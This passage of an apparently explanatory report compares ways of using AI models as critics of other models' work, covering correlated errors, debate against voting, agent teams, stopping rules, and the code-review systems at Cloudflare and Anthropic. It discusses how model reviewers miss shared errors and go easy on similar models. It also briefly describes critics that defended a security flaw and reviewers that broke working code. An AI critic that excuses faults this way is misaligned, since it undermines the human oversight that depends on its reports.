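$$150 \times \left(1 - \frac{94}{150} \times \frac{86}{150}\right) \approx 96$$

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors. If their detections had been independent, they would have been expected to find about 96, with 24 in common, but they had 35 in common. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors, including 63% of those Claude had found (35 of 56) but only 31% of those Claude had missed (29 of 94). The 31% is the relevant rate for someone adding GPT-5.4 as a second critic after Claude.

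The shortfall shows that the critics tend to miss the same errors, but not why. Shared training could be the cause, and so could some errors being harder to find than others. Suppose each critic independently finds each of 75 easy errors with probability 0.7 and each of 75 hard ones with probability 0.1. Each would find about 60 errors, and any two would have about 37 in common, whereas a calculation that ignores difficulty would predict 24. The matching software could have the same effect if it can't easily recognize descriptions of certain errors, since every critic would seem to miss them.

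If difficulty is the main cause, adding a third model of similar ability won't help much. Song's data fit this: adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised the total detected from 85 errors to 87. Song also checked whether mixed pairs did better in public data from another benchmark, where critics from early 2024 had judged whether whole responses contained an error. The mixed pairs detected 0.5 points more than same-model pairs, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

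### How often models make the same mistakes

The overlap in one small experiment could be a fluke, but a much larger study also found that models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

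Two models from the same company agreed on more errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more. When either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement on errors was about 5.5 points higher, even after controlling for company. So choosing a critic from another developer may provide less independence as both developers' models improve.

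*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) makes the same point with a simpler count: 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If each model had been right only a fifth of the time, independently of the others, we would expect about 3 such questions. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem of shared errors for a critic. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and a mistake in the answer key makes every good model appear to share an error. A code reviewer can be wrong in many more ways than a model choosing from a few options. These models are also at least a year old, although the trend with accuracy gives no reason to expect newer ones to be less alike.

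### Favouring familiar work

Shared errors are easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above comparable text by others. Song cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found this tendency in 2024. A model that favors its own text might well overlook faults in it, and people often give this as the reason to use a different model as the critic.

A critic can also overrate related models without preferring their style. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models, so style played no part. Models less accurate than the "judge" still got inflated marks, especially those from the same company, because they shared some of its mistakes and those mistakes were marked correct. Disguising the author's style might eliminate self-preference, but it wouldn't correct this bias.

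Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how much a critic's leniency towards similar models costs. They used 37 open models, nine sets of problems and critics that either accepted or rejected an answer. The author model would keep answering until the critic accepted. With the symbols of the one-round model, where *p* is the chance that an answer is right, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the gain in accuracy is at most

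$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)} - p$$

Suppose 60% of answers are right before review (*p* = 0.6) and the critic wrongly rejects 10% of those (*f* = 0.1). If the critic detects half the wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right rises by 13 points. With a more lenient critic that detects 30% of the wrong answers, it rises by only 6.

Gains were usually smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the author model and the critic came from different families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Critics accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the author model's. Each critic saw only the problem and the answer, so what Lu and colleagues call self-verification is fresh-session review, and the critics were lenient even without the original conversation.

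Part of the explanation may be that newer models already check their work while they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3, a strong family, and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from two older families.

### Mixed critics on summaries

*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of critics from the same model with pairs from two different models. Each pair looked for sentences in summaries that the source document did not support, and debated their verdicts for up to ten rounds. The scores below are the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would give 50.

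| Critic | Summaries of interviews | Summaries of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Two copies of Claude | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| MiniCheck (trained for the task) | 72.8 | 69.8 |
| AlignScore (trained for the task) | 70.8 | 71.6 |

A second copy of the same model added almost nothing, while a different model added about 2 points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally good, so this is a better test than Song's of whether a different model helps simply because it is different. But each test had only about 325 sentences, so gaps of this size may be partly due to chance.

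Mixing models helped most with finding the faulty sentences. Two copies of one model did as well or better at explaining the fault or rewriting the sentence. In the full loop, mixing raised the MiniCheck faithfulness score on the interviews from 74.4 to 82.4, but GPT-4o doing all the steps alone reached 79.2. As the table shows, MiniCheck's agreement with human judges is far from perfect.

### Stronger and specially trained critics

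*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* has the clearest evidence on the critic's strength. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and each then reviewed both sets in a new session without running any code. The critic had to return either the original program or its own revision. A program counted as correct if it passed tests that neither model had seen.

| Author model | Critic | Right before | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Right after |
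|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

A critic isn't necessarily useful just because it is a different model. GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse. Its repair and breakage rates on those programs give a stopping level of about 71%, far below where Claude started. In one case, it replaced a working method for computing medians with one that failed. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own work, it gained 13 points, compared with 18 from the stronger critic.

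The instructions may have made the weaker critic look worse, because it had to return a program every time and was never required to decide first whether the draft needed changing. At least one of the repairs to GPT-5.5's drafts didn't involve programming, where Claude removed formatting marks that had kept the test software from reading the answer. The experiment also covered only one pair of models, so the pattern may not hold for others.

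Training a critic for the task can also add skill, but the results depend on the training. Xie and colleagues trained a critic of programs on test outcomes, and it worked well. MiniCheck and AlignScore, trained to compare summaries with documents, roughly matched the general models on interviews but fell behind them on meetings. A specialist critic can easily go out of date as general models improve.

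### One developer's log

All of these are experiments. There is less evidence from ordinary work, and what follows comes from one developer. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objected that Anthropic's review process for Claude Code uses only Claude, and went through five weeks of logs from a setup that adds other models. In 51 cases, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change after Claude had. 45 of these reviews found at least one bug that Claude accepted after checking, and 29 found a serious one. About one finding in four was wrong.

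Some of the bugs were worth finding. One counted a refund twice after a payment system timed out, and Codex and Grok found it separately. Another let one user read another's files.

But 29 out of 51 is not the rate at which Claude misses serious bugs, for several reasons, most of which paddo acknowledges. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort, and programmers had changed some of the code between the two reviews, so some bugs were new. A small model extracted the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them. The 51 reviews are far from independent trials, since one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious bug, and all 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes. Claude also decided which findings were false, and it may have rejected some that were right.

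The log also has no control, because nobody gave the same 51 changes to Claude a second time. Another Claude review would surely have found something, given how much Song's fresh sessions varied from run to run. paddo does report a hint that some gaps are stable. When paddo had models redo old changes, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs of one change, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, every model from every developer failed. These were tests of writing code, though, and a model may notice a fault in review that it would have made itself.

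### Which critic to use

A team with two models should usually have the better one write the draft. In the competition-programming experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 alone was right 91.4% of the time at $0.23 per task, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as its critic was right 89.7% of the time at $0.44. Using a strong model to correct a weaker one makes sense only if the weaker one has to write the draft for some reason.

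The critic should be at least as good at the task as the author model. The main evidence is that GPT-5.5 damaged Claude's programs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's low scores also support this. If only a weaker critic is available, it is probably safer to let it report faults and have the author model check them before anything changes. paddo's setup works this way and filters out the quarter of findings that Claude judges wrong.

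For the first review, a fresh session of the author model is good enough, at least on code. The evidence that a fresh session beats a single self-review is weak, but it needs few extra resources and clearly beats asking for a review twice in the same conversation. For documents, Song's results suggest starting with a strong outside model.

A second review should come from a different model of similar strength. Lu and colleagues' results, the summary experiment and the comparison of 85 errors with 64 all support this. If the outside model is clearly the better critic, using it twice may be nearly as good. A third critic seems hardly worth adding.

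Training a critic is worth considering only when a team has many similar pieces of work and a reliable record of which were right, such as test results. Xie and colleagues had both for programs, but few teams have them for reports.

None of these experiments tested a team's own models on its own work, so a team with the resources should keep a file of past errors and run its critics on them. It should measure the share of the first critic's missed errors that the second critic finds.

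## Arranging the exchange and deciding when to stop

A developer with a budget of fifteen model calls for one question could use them for a single draft with seven rounds of critique and revision, for five models that answer and then debate for two rounds, or for fifteen separate answers and a vote. On questions with short answers, voting has usually done about as well as debate or better, with fewer calls. But a developer can't take a vote among five different programs or reports. For most work people want from loops, the models have to exchange comments, and someone has to decide when the exchange ends.

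### Four arrangements and what they cost

When an author model and a critic take turns, each call can start only after the previous one finishes. The log function took six calls: a draft, two critiques, two revisions, and a final critique that found no problems. In general, *T* rounds of critique and revision followed by an approving critique take 2*T* + 2 calls, including the draft.

A majority vote among *N* models takes *N* calls, which can all run at once.

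A debate starts with the same *N* first answers. In each of *T* rounds, every model then reads all the answers and writes a new one. The total is *N*(*T* + 1) calls, or 15 for five models and two rounds. The calls in the debate rounds cost more than the first ones because each includes all the answers as input.

A coordinator model divides the task among several workers, checks their work and sends back whatever isn't good enough. Dividing the task takes one call, and each round takes one call per worker plus one for the check. Three workers and two rounds therefore take 9 calls if each worker needs only one call per round. But workers are often agents that take many steps, each requiring a call, and at ten steps per worker per round the total is 63.

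### What a vote can do

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

If 25 models are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If five models with the same accuracy always give the same answer, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. Real models fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement. If the five gave the same answer on half the questions and answered independently on the rest, the majority would be right 64% of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy when the models are weak. Five independent models that are each right 40% of the time produce a right majority only 32% of the time.

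Voting works better on questions with many possible wrong answers, because the wrong votes are more likely to be split. If no two models ever gave the same wrong answer, two right answers out of five would be enough to win, and the models in the example would succeed 91% of the time. Models often choose the same wrong answer, so the real figure is lower.

A team can vote on a critic's findings, because each reported fault is either real or not, but it can't usefully vote on whole programs. In the Anthropic process Wang describes, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and verifier agents vote on each finding. Only findings with enough votes become comments, according to a Japanese summary, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. Suppose each verifier confirms 80% of real faults and 30% of false alarms. If a finding needs two votes out of three and the verifiers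 err independently, 90% of the real faults get through but only 22% of the false alarms. Verifiers that share a model will probably do worse, because they make some of the same errors.

### Debate as an urn

Most debates between models end in a vote, so when a debate beats a single model, the vote alone may explain the gain. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used a mathematical model and experiments to separate the effect of debating from the effect of voting.

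In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The numbers of balls are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution, then uses them to draw an answer, so its overall chance of giving an answer equals the share of balls in that answer's colour. In each round of debate, the agent reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

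Say that five identical agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average three of the five will answer correctly. Each agent then adds three right balls and two wrong ones, and its share of right balls stays at 6 out of 10. If four agents happen to answer correctly, the share rises to 7 out of 10, and if only two do, it falls to 5 out of 10. The rises and falls cancel on average. With *A* balls in the urn, *N* agents and a share *p* of right balls, the expected share after the next round is

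$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{A\,p_{t-1} + N\,p_{t-1}}{A + N} = p_{t-1}$$

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. A particular debate may well drift towards the right answer or away from it, but debate doesn't improve the average agent.

The final vote can even get slightly worse. In the example, a vote before the debate is right 68% of the time, and a vote after one round works out to be right 67% of the time. The average agent is still right 60% of the time, but the agents have all read the same answers, so they now tend to be right or wrong together.

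The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition holds when the agents are identical and everyone reads everyone. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own earlier answers, so the model predicts no average gain from self-review either. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours. When the agents differ, the group's overall belief still does not change on average if everyone reads everyone and all the urns hold the same number of balls.

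A more questionable assumption is that an agent adds one ball for every answer, whether the argument behind it is sound or absurd. People expect debate to work because good arguments persuade more than bad ones, and the urn model leaves that out. Debate could still help, but the theorem shows that exchanging answers is not enough, and that any gain has to come from the agents' ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Models can sometimes do this. Claude Haiku gained 18 points from reviewing its own solutions to logic formulas, where checking is easy, and the urn model can't easily explain that gain.

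### What happened on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues then ran debates among five copies of a small open model on seven tests, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. The table gives the average accuracy across the tests. The numbers of calls were calculated from the formulas above.

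| Arrangement | Calls per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote scored highest, using a third as many model calls as the shortest debate. Longer debates scored lower than the shortest one, and a version in which a central agent combined the answers scored lower still, at 65.5% and 60.9% after two rounds.

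The averages somewhat overstate the advantage of voting over debate. On the 100-question arithmetic test, the vote among Qwen agents scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without that test, Qwen's average is slightly higher for debate (73.4%) than for voting (73.2%), while Llama's is still about 2.5 points higher for voting. Two rounds of debate seem to have added nothing reliable to a vote, but these results don't seem to show that they usually do harm.

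The theory predicts that the average accuracy of the individual agents will stay level from round to round. For Qwen, it stayed within about a point on four tests, fell by 4 to 5 points on both mathematics tests and from 49% to 40% on formal logic, and rose noticeably on none. That looks more like a slow decline than a martingale. Some of the loss may also have come earlier, since a single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic questions right but the debating agents averaged only 54% in round 1.

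Larger models gave much the same result. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the two-round debate 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and the debate were mostly within a point of each other on four tests. Giving the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped a little on the medical questions, where two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and a vote 82.4%. All of these models are now old, and stronger ones may judge arguments better.

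Choi and colleagues suggest that debate beat voting in some earlier studies because the software that extracted the final number from each answer often failed. Debate may have helped agents write answers that the software could read. With an earlier study's extraction method, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

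### Giving the debate a direction

Debate would raise agents' average accuracy if they could recognise a right answer and keep it. Choi and colleagues tested the extreme case, using the answer key to lock every right answer in place. The average accuracy of the Qwen agents rose from 71% to 83% after five rounds, well above the vote. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so they also tried having each agent keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. After two rounds, this reached 76.3%, about 3 points more than ordinary debate, but a plain vote had scored 76.9% with fewer model calls.

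Other researchers have responded to the martingale result by changing what the agents share or where they start. In one proposal, the agents state how confident they are, and confident answers count for more. If each right answer in the urn example adds one and a half balls and each wrong answer still adds one, the expected share of right balls rises from 0.60 to about 0.65 in a round. This works only if models are more confident when they are right, since a confidently wrong model would move the group toward the wrong answer.

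When agents start with more diverse answers, at least one of them is more likely to be right. But diversity alone doesn't make the others adopt the right answer, and it also improves a plain vote. A fair test of debate would therefore compare it with a vote among equally diverse answers.

A more ingenious method is to have agents predict their peers' answers as well as give their own. Suppose three of five agents make a tempting mistake and predict that everyone will agree with them. The other two know the right answer but predict that most agents will make that mistake. The right answer then gets more votes than the group predicted, which is a reason to favour it over the majority's answer. The method depends on the minority understanding the majority's error, so it doesn't help when the minority is simply confused.

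All three ideas address the right assumption, but a vote can also use confidence ratings and predictions without any debate. Each idea therefore needs to outperform a vote that uses the same information and the same number of model calls.

### Coordinators and teams of agents

Voting suits benchmark questions with one short answer, but a team might suit work with many steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams with single agents on this kind of work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. This group, from Google and MIT, is not the Kim and colleagues who measured correlated errors. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on four benchmarks, and eight of the models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations.

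The study compared a single agent, independent workers, a debate, a coordinator with workers, and a hybrid in which the coordinator's workers could also talk to each other. A program joined the independent workers' outputs together without a vote, so the study doesn't compare coordination with voting.

The table gives teams' performance as a percentage change from a single agent's, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks.

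| Task | Single agent's score | Independent workers | Debate | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, teams of independent workers did 1.7% better than a single agent, while teams with a coordinator did 19.2% worse. Averaged over all the results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

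The agents' records make the extremes easy to understand. An analyst's question about a company divides into news, official filings and effects on operations, so three workers can each investigate one and a coordinator can combine the results. To craft an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and presses a button. A coordinator assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The messages took up steps that a single agent would have used for the task.

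Kim and colleagues matched compute by giving every arrangement the same total limit on steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than the single agent. The teams still had overheads of 58% for independent workers, 285% for a coordinator and 515% for the hybrid, so the study seems to have matched the limit on steps rather than what each system used.

### The 45% threshold and the 17-fold errors

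Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to the results, a formula that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, a single agent's score on the task and several measures of coordination. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The effect turns negative when *P* exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that level, more agents are supposed to make things worse.

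The general tendency is plausible, since a better single agent leaves less for others to fix. The exact threshold is much less certain, because it depends on the 0.040 estimate, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even its sign is uncertain. There are also exceptions in both directions, as debate beat single agents on office tasks, where they scored 63%, and the coordinator did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where they scored 34%. Six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of a high starting score from other differences between tasks such as Minecraft and financial analysis.

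Independent workers amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 in a debate and 4.4 under a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced while working, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. They don't mean that teams failed 17 times as many tasks. Single agents failed 53% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

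A coordinator that checks the workers seems to contain errors better than no check, and the table supports this on five of the six tasks. But the "17 times" amplification figure no longer helped to predict success once the regression accounted for the other measures, so it is weak evidence for adding a coordinator.

The regression's predictions have a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373. *R*² is the share of the variation in scores that a formula accounts for, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the formula does no better than guessing the average score every time. Cross-validation fits the formula to four fifths of the configurations and tests it on the rest, then repeats this until each fifth has been tested, so that memorising the data doesn't improve the result. At 0.373, the typical error is about a fifth smaller than it would be from guessing the average (√(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79). *R*²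 varied a lot between the five tests, with a standard deviation of 0.170.

A much simpler formula, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the elaborate measures of coordination added almost nothing to the prediction of scores. Kim and colleagues report more success in choosing the best arrangement, which the full formula got right for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the others, so this is weak evidence that the formula would choose well for a new kind of task. A manager would probably learn more by trying a single agent and a small team on thirty examples of their own work.

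### More roles and more rounds

A team of models can also work in sequence, each passing its output to the next. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) tested a sequence of five roles on Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The roles were to restate the request, plan, do the work, check it and write the final answer. The paper compared this with an author model that reviewed its own answer once.

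| Arrangement | School mathematics | Short Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 75.0% | 96.3% |
| Five roles, exchanging structured data | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| Five roles, exchanging plain text | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Two calls, second always returns a program or answer | 86.2% | 66.5% |

The fall to 45% came mostly from formatting errors. The roles had to exchange their results in JSON, a strict format for data, and the small model often got the brackets wrong, so the next role received a mixture of broken data and text. Switching to plain text with the same five roles recovered 37 points on mathematics.

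The title slightly overstates the benefit of the second call. On mathematics, the first of the two calls already scored 85.4%, apparently because its instructions were better than those for the single call in the table. On this evidence, one call with good instructions does better than five agents. The second call, which reviewed the first, corrected five answers and made one correct answer wrong.

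The second call fixed 4 programs and broke 51. Its instructions required it always to return a finished function, so the model rewrote code that already worked. When Prajapati and Mohite dropped that requirement, the second call fixed 2 programs and broke none. Changing that one instruction made a difference of 30 points, more than any difference between vote and debate in the experiments with larger models. The study covers one small model and two easy benchmarks, but anyone who runs a loop can make the same change and let the critic return "no change needed".

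Further rounds of review have a poor record when the critic has only its own opinion to go on. In one study of repeated review, false positives rose by 62%. In another, models listed the limitations of research papers, and a second round of feedback made the lists worse. More false positives may be acceptable if the longer list of findings also contains more real errors. A person can discard the false ones, but an author model in an automatic loop may act on every finding.

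With good feedback, gains continued after the first round, both with Xie and colleagues' trained critic and with the reasoning models that had access to failed tests. The right number of rounds seems to depend mainly on whether the critic can still find real problems.

### When to stop

A passed test is the best reason to stop, since the loop then doesn't revise programs that already work. But an author model that can't fix a fault will keep revising until the money runs out, so even a loop with tests needs a limit.

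A critic's approval is less reliable, because a critic can approve a faulty change or keep objecting to a sound one. Suppose that a critic has a 60% chance of detecting a certain fault in each review, and the author model can't repair it. Because the loop ends the first time the critic misses the fault, the chance that the faulty change has been approved rises from 40% after one review to 64% after two. A critic that raises at least one false alarm in 90% of its reviews will take ten reviews on average to approve a faultless change.

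InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. The team's rules help explain how this could happen. According to @IT, every finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes the discussion with a reason. Each fix gives the critic new code to examine, and a single new finding is enough to keep the loop going.

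InfoQ also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Anthropic's system labels such findings "Pre-existing". In a large codebase, a critic that looks beyond the change may never run out of things to report. Restricting it to faults that the change introduced would remove one source of endless rounds, and old bugs could go on a separate list.

A fixed cap on the number of rounds would also have ended the loop. The rule is blunt, but the one-round model supports a low cap. In the earlier example, each round closed 40% of the distance to the stopping level, so three rounds would close 78% of it and another 47 would add little. A cap only limits how long the loop runs, though. A change that reaches the cap with findings still open has not passed review, even if the loop merges it.

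A loop with a time limit still needs a limit on rounds. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes Anthropic's `/ship` command, which opens a pull request, reviews it and then keeps working on failed checks and comments. It stops when someone merges or closes the pull request, when the user ends it manually, or after seven days. Fifty rounds fitted into one night, so seven days would leave room for several hundred.

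Stopping when the models agree is convenient because it requires no tests or judge, but agreement is most informative before the models have read each other's answers. If the five independent models in the voting example all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 88% of the time. After a debate, the models may agree only because they have persuaded each other, and the answer they agree on can be wrong.

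A sensible rule for most loops is to stop as soon as the external check passes, or after two or three rounds if it doesn't. Without an external check, one round is usually enough, and a second is worth running only if the critic found a real, serious fault in the first round. The program should keep every version because the last one may not be the best, as the engineer in Anthropic's web design experiments regularly found. If serious findings are still open at the round limit, the work and the findings should go to a person.

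## Running the loop on code

A loop on code can combine a critic's opinion with an external check in every round by running the code. Software teams now run larger loops than the one that repaired the log function, with several critics instead of one and a separate set of agents that tries to refute the critics' findings.

### One change from start to finish

Suppose a team wants a web page that shows customers the latest entries in their log. The page's URL contains the customer's ID and the number of entries to show. The author model writes the page around the first version of the log function, `entries[-n:]`, and runs the team's test suite. One test crashes on a misspelled name, the author model corrects the spelling, and the tests pass. Without this step, the critics would spend time on faults that the tests can find in seconds.

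Three critics then read the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. The logic critic reports that a request for 0 entries shows the whole log. The security critic reports that customers can read each other's logs by editing the number in the address. The crash critic reports that the page will fail for a new customer whose log is empty. A single critic told to look for everything might well have reported the problem with 0 and missed the security hole.

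A developer writing on techtrenches.dev describes a security hole in a chat program that let any user write to any conversation by changing an identifier in the request. The model that had written the code caught the hole when it reviewed the code in a separate session.

Other agents now try to refute each finding. One opens the page with an empty log and gets an empty page instead of the reported crash, so the loop drops that finding. Another logs in as customer 17, asks for customer 18's log and receives it, which confirms the security hole. Without this step, the author model would also act on the false alarm and might break the page while trying to fix it. Models can raise false alarms even on trivial code. Springer Nature Communities' *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a file whose only line wrote a message to an error log. The line was harmless, but the models reported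 several kinds of vulnerability in it.

Refutation also discards some real findings. If the critics find 60% of the real faults and the refuting agents let 90% of those through, only 54% reach the author model. Refutation also can't recover a fault that the critics excused. In the chat program, the code hid the "copy" button from visitors who hadn't logged in. Both critics defended this, arguing that such visitors should only be able to read. The developer had to point out that copying text to their own clipboard is a way of reading it.

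A coordinator then merges duplicate findings and ranks the rest, with the security hole first, the request for 0 entries next, and any remark about a variable name last. If every finding had the same weight, trivial remarks could keep the loop going for many rounds. Anthropic's documentation suggests a rule that later reviews report only important findings, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach a seventh round over style alone.

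The author model corrects the log function and adds a check that the number in the address belongs to the person who has logged in. Then everything runs again, and a test fails because the new check locks out support staff, who use the same page to help customers. The critics also have to read the new diff, because the tests passed while the security hole was open and so can't show whether the repair closed it.

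Cheng (2026), in *Detect–Repair–Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, describes this cycle as a common way to handle security in practice but notes a lack of benchmarks that test it on whole projects. There is better evidence that repairs need checking. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) used more than 20,000 issues (reported bugs and requests) from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The open model Llama 3.3 introduced 135 new vulnerabilities while resolving these issues, while human developers had introduced 12 when resolving the same ones. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and it still introduced less than one vulnerability per hundred issues. But all four agent systems in the study also introduced vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed by hand. Vulnerable changes tended to be broader, especially in the number of files they touched.

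The chat program needed four rounds of code review. The critics found seven problems in the first round, five more over the next two, and none in the last.

### Cloudflare's reviewers

Engineers at Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, first tried a much simpler method, giving a model the diff and asking it to find bugs. The model made many vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it.

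The engineers replaced the single broad prompt with up to seven specialised reviewers, each with a list of what to report and a list of what to ignore. For example, the security reviewer should report passwords left in the code and ways around a login, but ignore risks that depend on unlikely conditions and faults in old code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare considers the list of things to ignore more valuable. In the one-round model, such a list lowers the false-alarm rate *f*. It may also lower the detection rate *d*, because some risks that look unlikely turn out to be real. Cloudflare has published no measurement of either rate.

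The coordinator runs on the strongest models because it has the hardest job. It decides which findings are speculative or false, and reads the source code when it is unsure. It then approves an otherwise clean change that has a single warning, but blocks the merge if there is even one critical finding.

The number of agents depends on the size of the change and on whether it touches code for logins or encryption.

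| Type of review | Changes it covers | Agents | Reviews in 30 days | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger or security-sensitive | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (another name for pull requests). Half the reviews finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Each merge request went through 2.7 reviews on average, because the system runs again when an engineer submits fixes. The average review cost $1.19, so the month's reviews cost about $156,000, or about $3.25 per merge request.

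Engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass". They did so 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests, and Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other. It is weaker evidence of the reviewers' accuracy than it seems, because the system leans towards approval and most engineers never need an override. A better denominator would be the number of merge requests the system blocked, which Cloudflare doesn't give. An engineer who disagrees with a finding can also reply "won't fix", and the system then treats the finding as settled. But some overrides may have been for urgent repairs rather than wrong verdicts.

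The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. In Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer, 55% were suggestions, 40% were warnings and 5% were critical. Some faults probably appear several times in the total, because each new review has to repeat any finding that is still open. Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in its table the code quality reviewer's share is 8.6%.

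Cloudflare doesn't regard the system as a replacement for human review. The AI reviewers lack information about why engineers designed the software the way they did. If a change alters an interface that other programs use, the reviewers can flag it but can't confirm that someone has updated all those programs. They also have difficulty detecting bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

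### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's Code Review, announced in March 2026, finds, checks and ranks faults much as the loop on the customers' log page does. A review takes about 20 minutes on average, and customers usually pay $15 to $25 for it. That price is more than ten times Cloudflare's average, although Cloudflare's figure is what it spends on its own system. Anthropic also presents Code Review as a deeper and more expensive check than its other review tool. Customers who run it after every submission pay each time, so at Cloudflare's rate of 2.7 reviews per pull request, each one would cost roughly $40 to $68.

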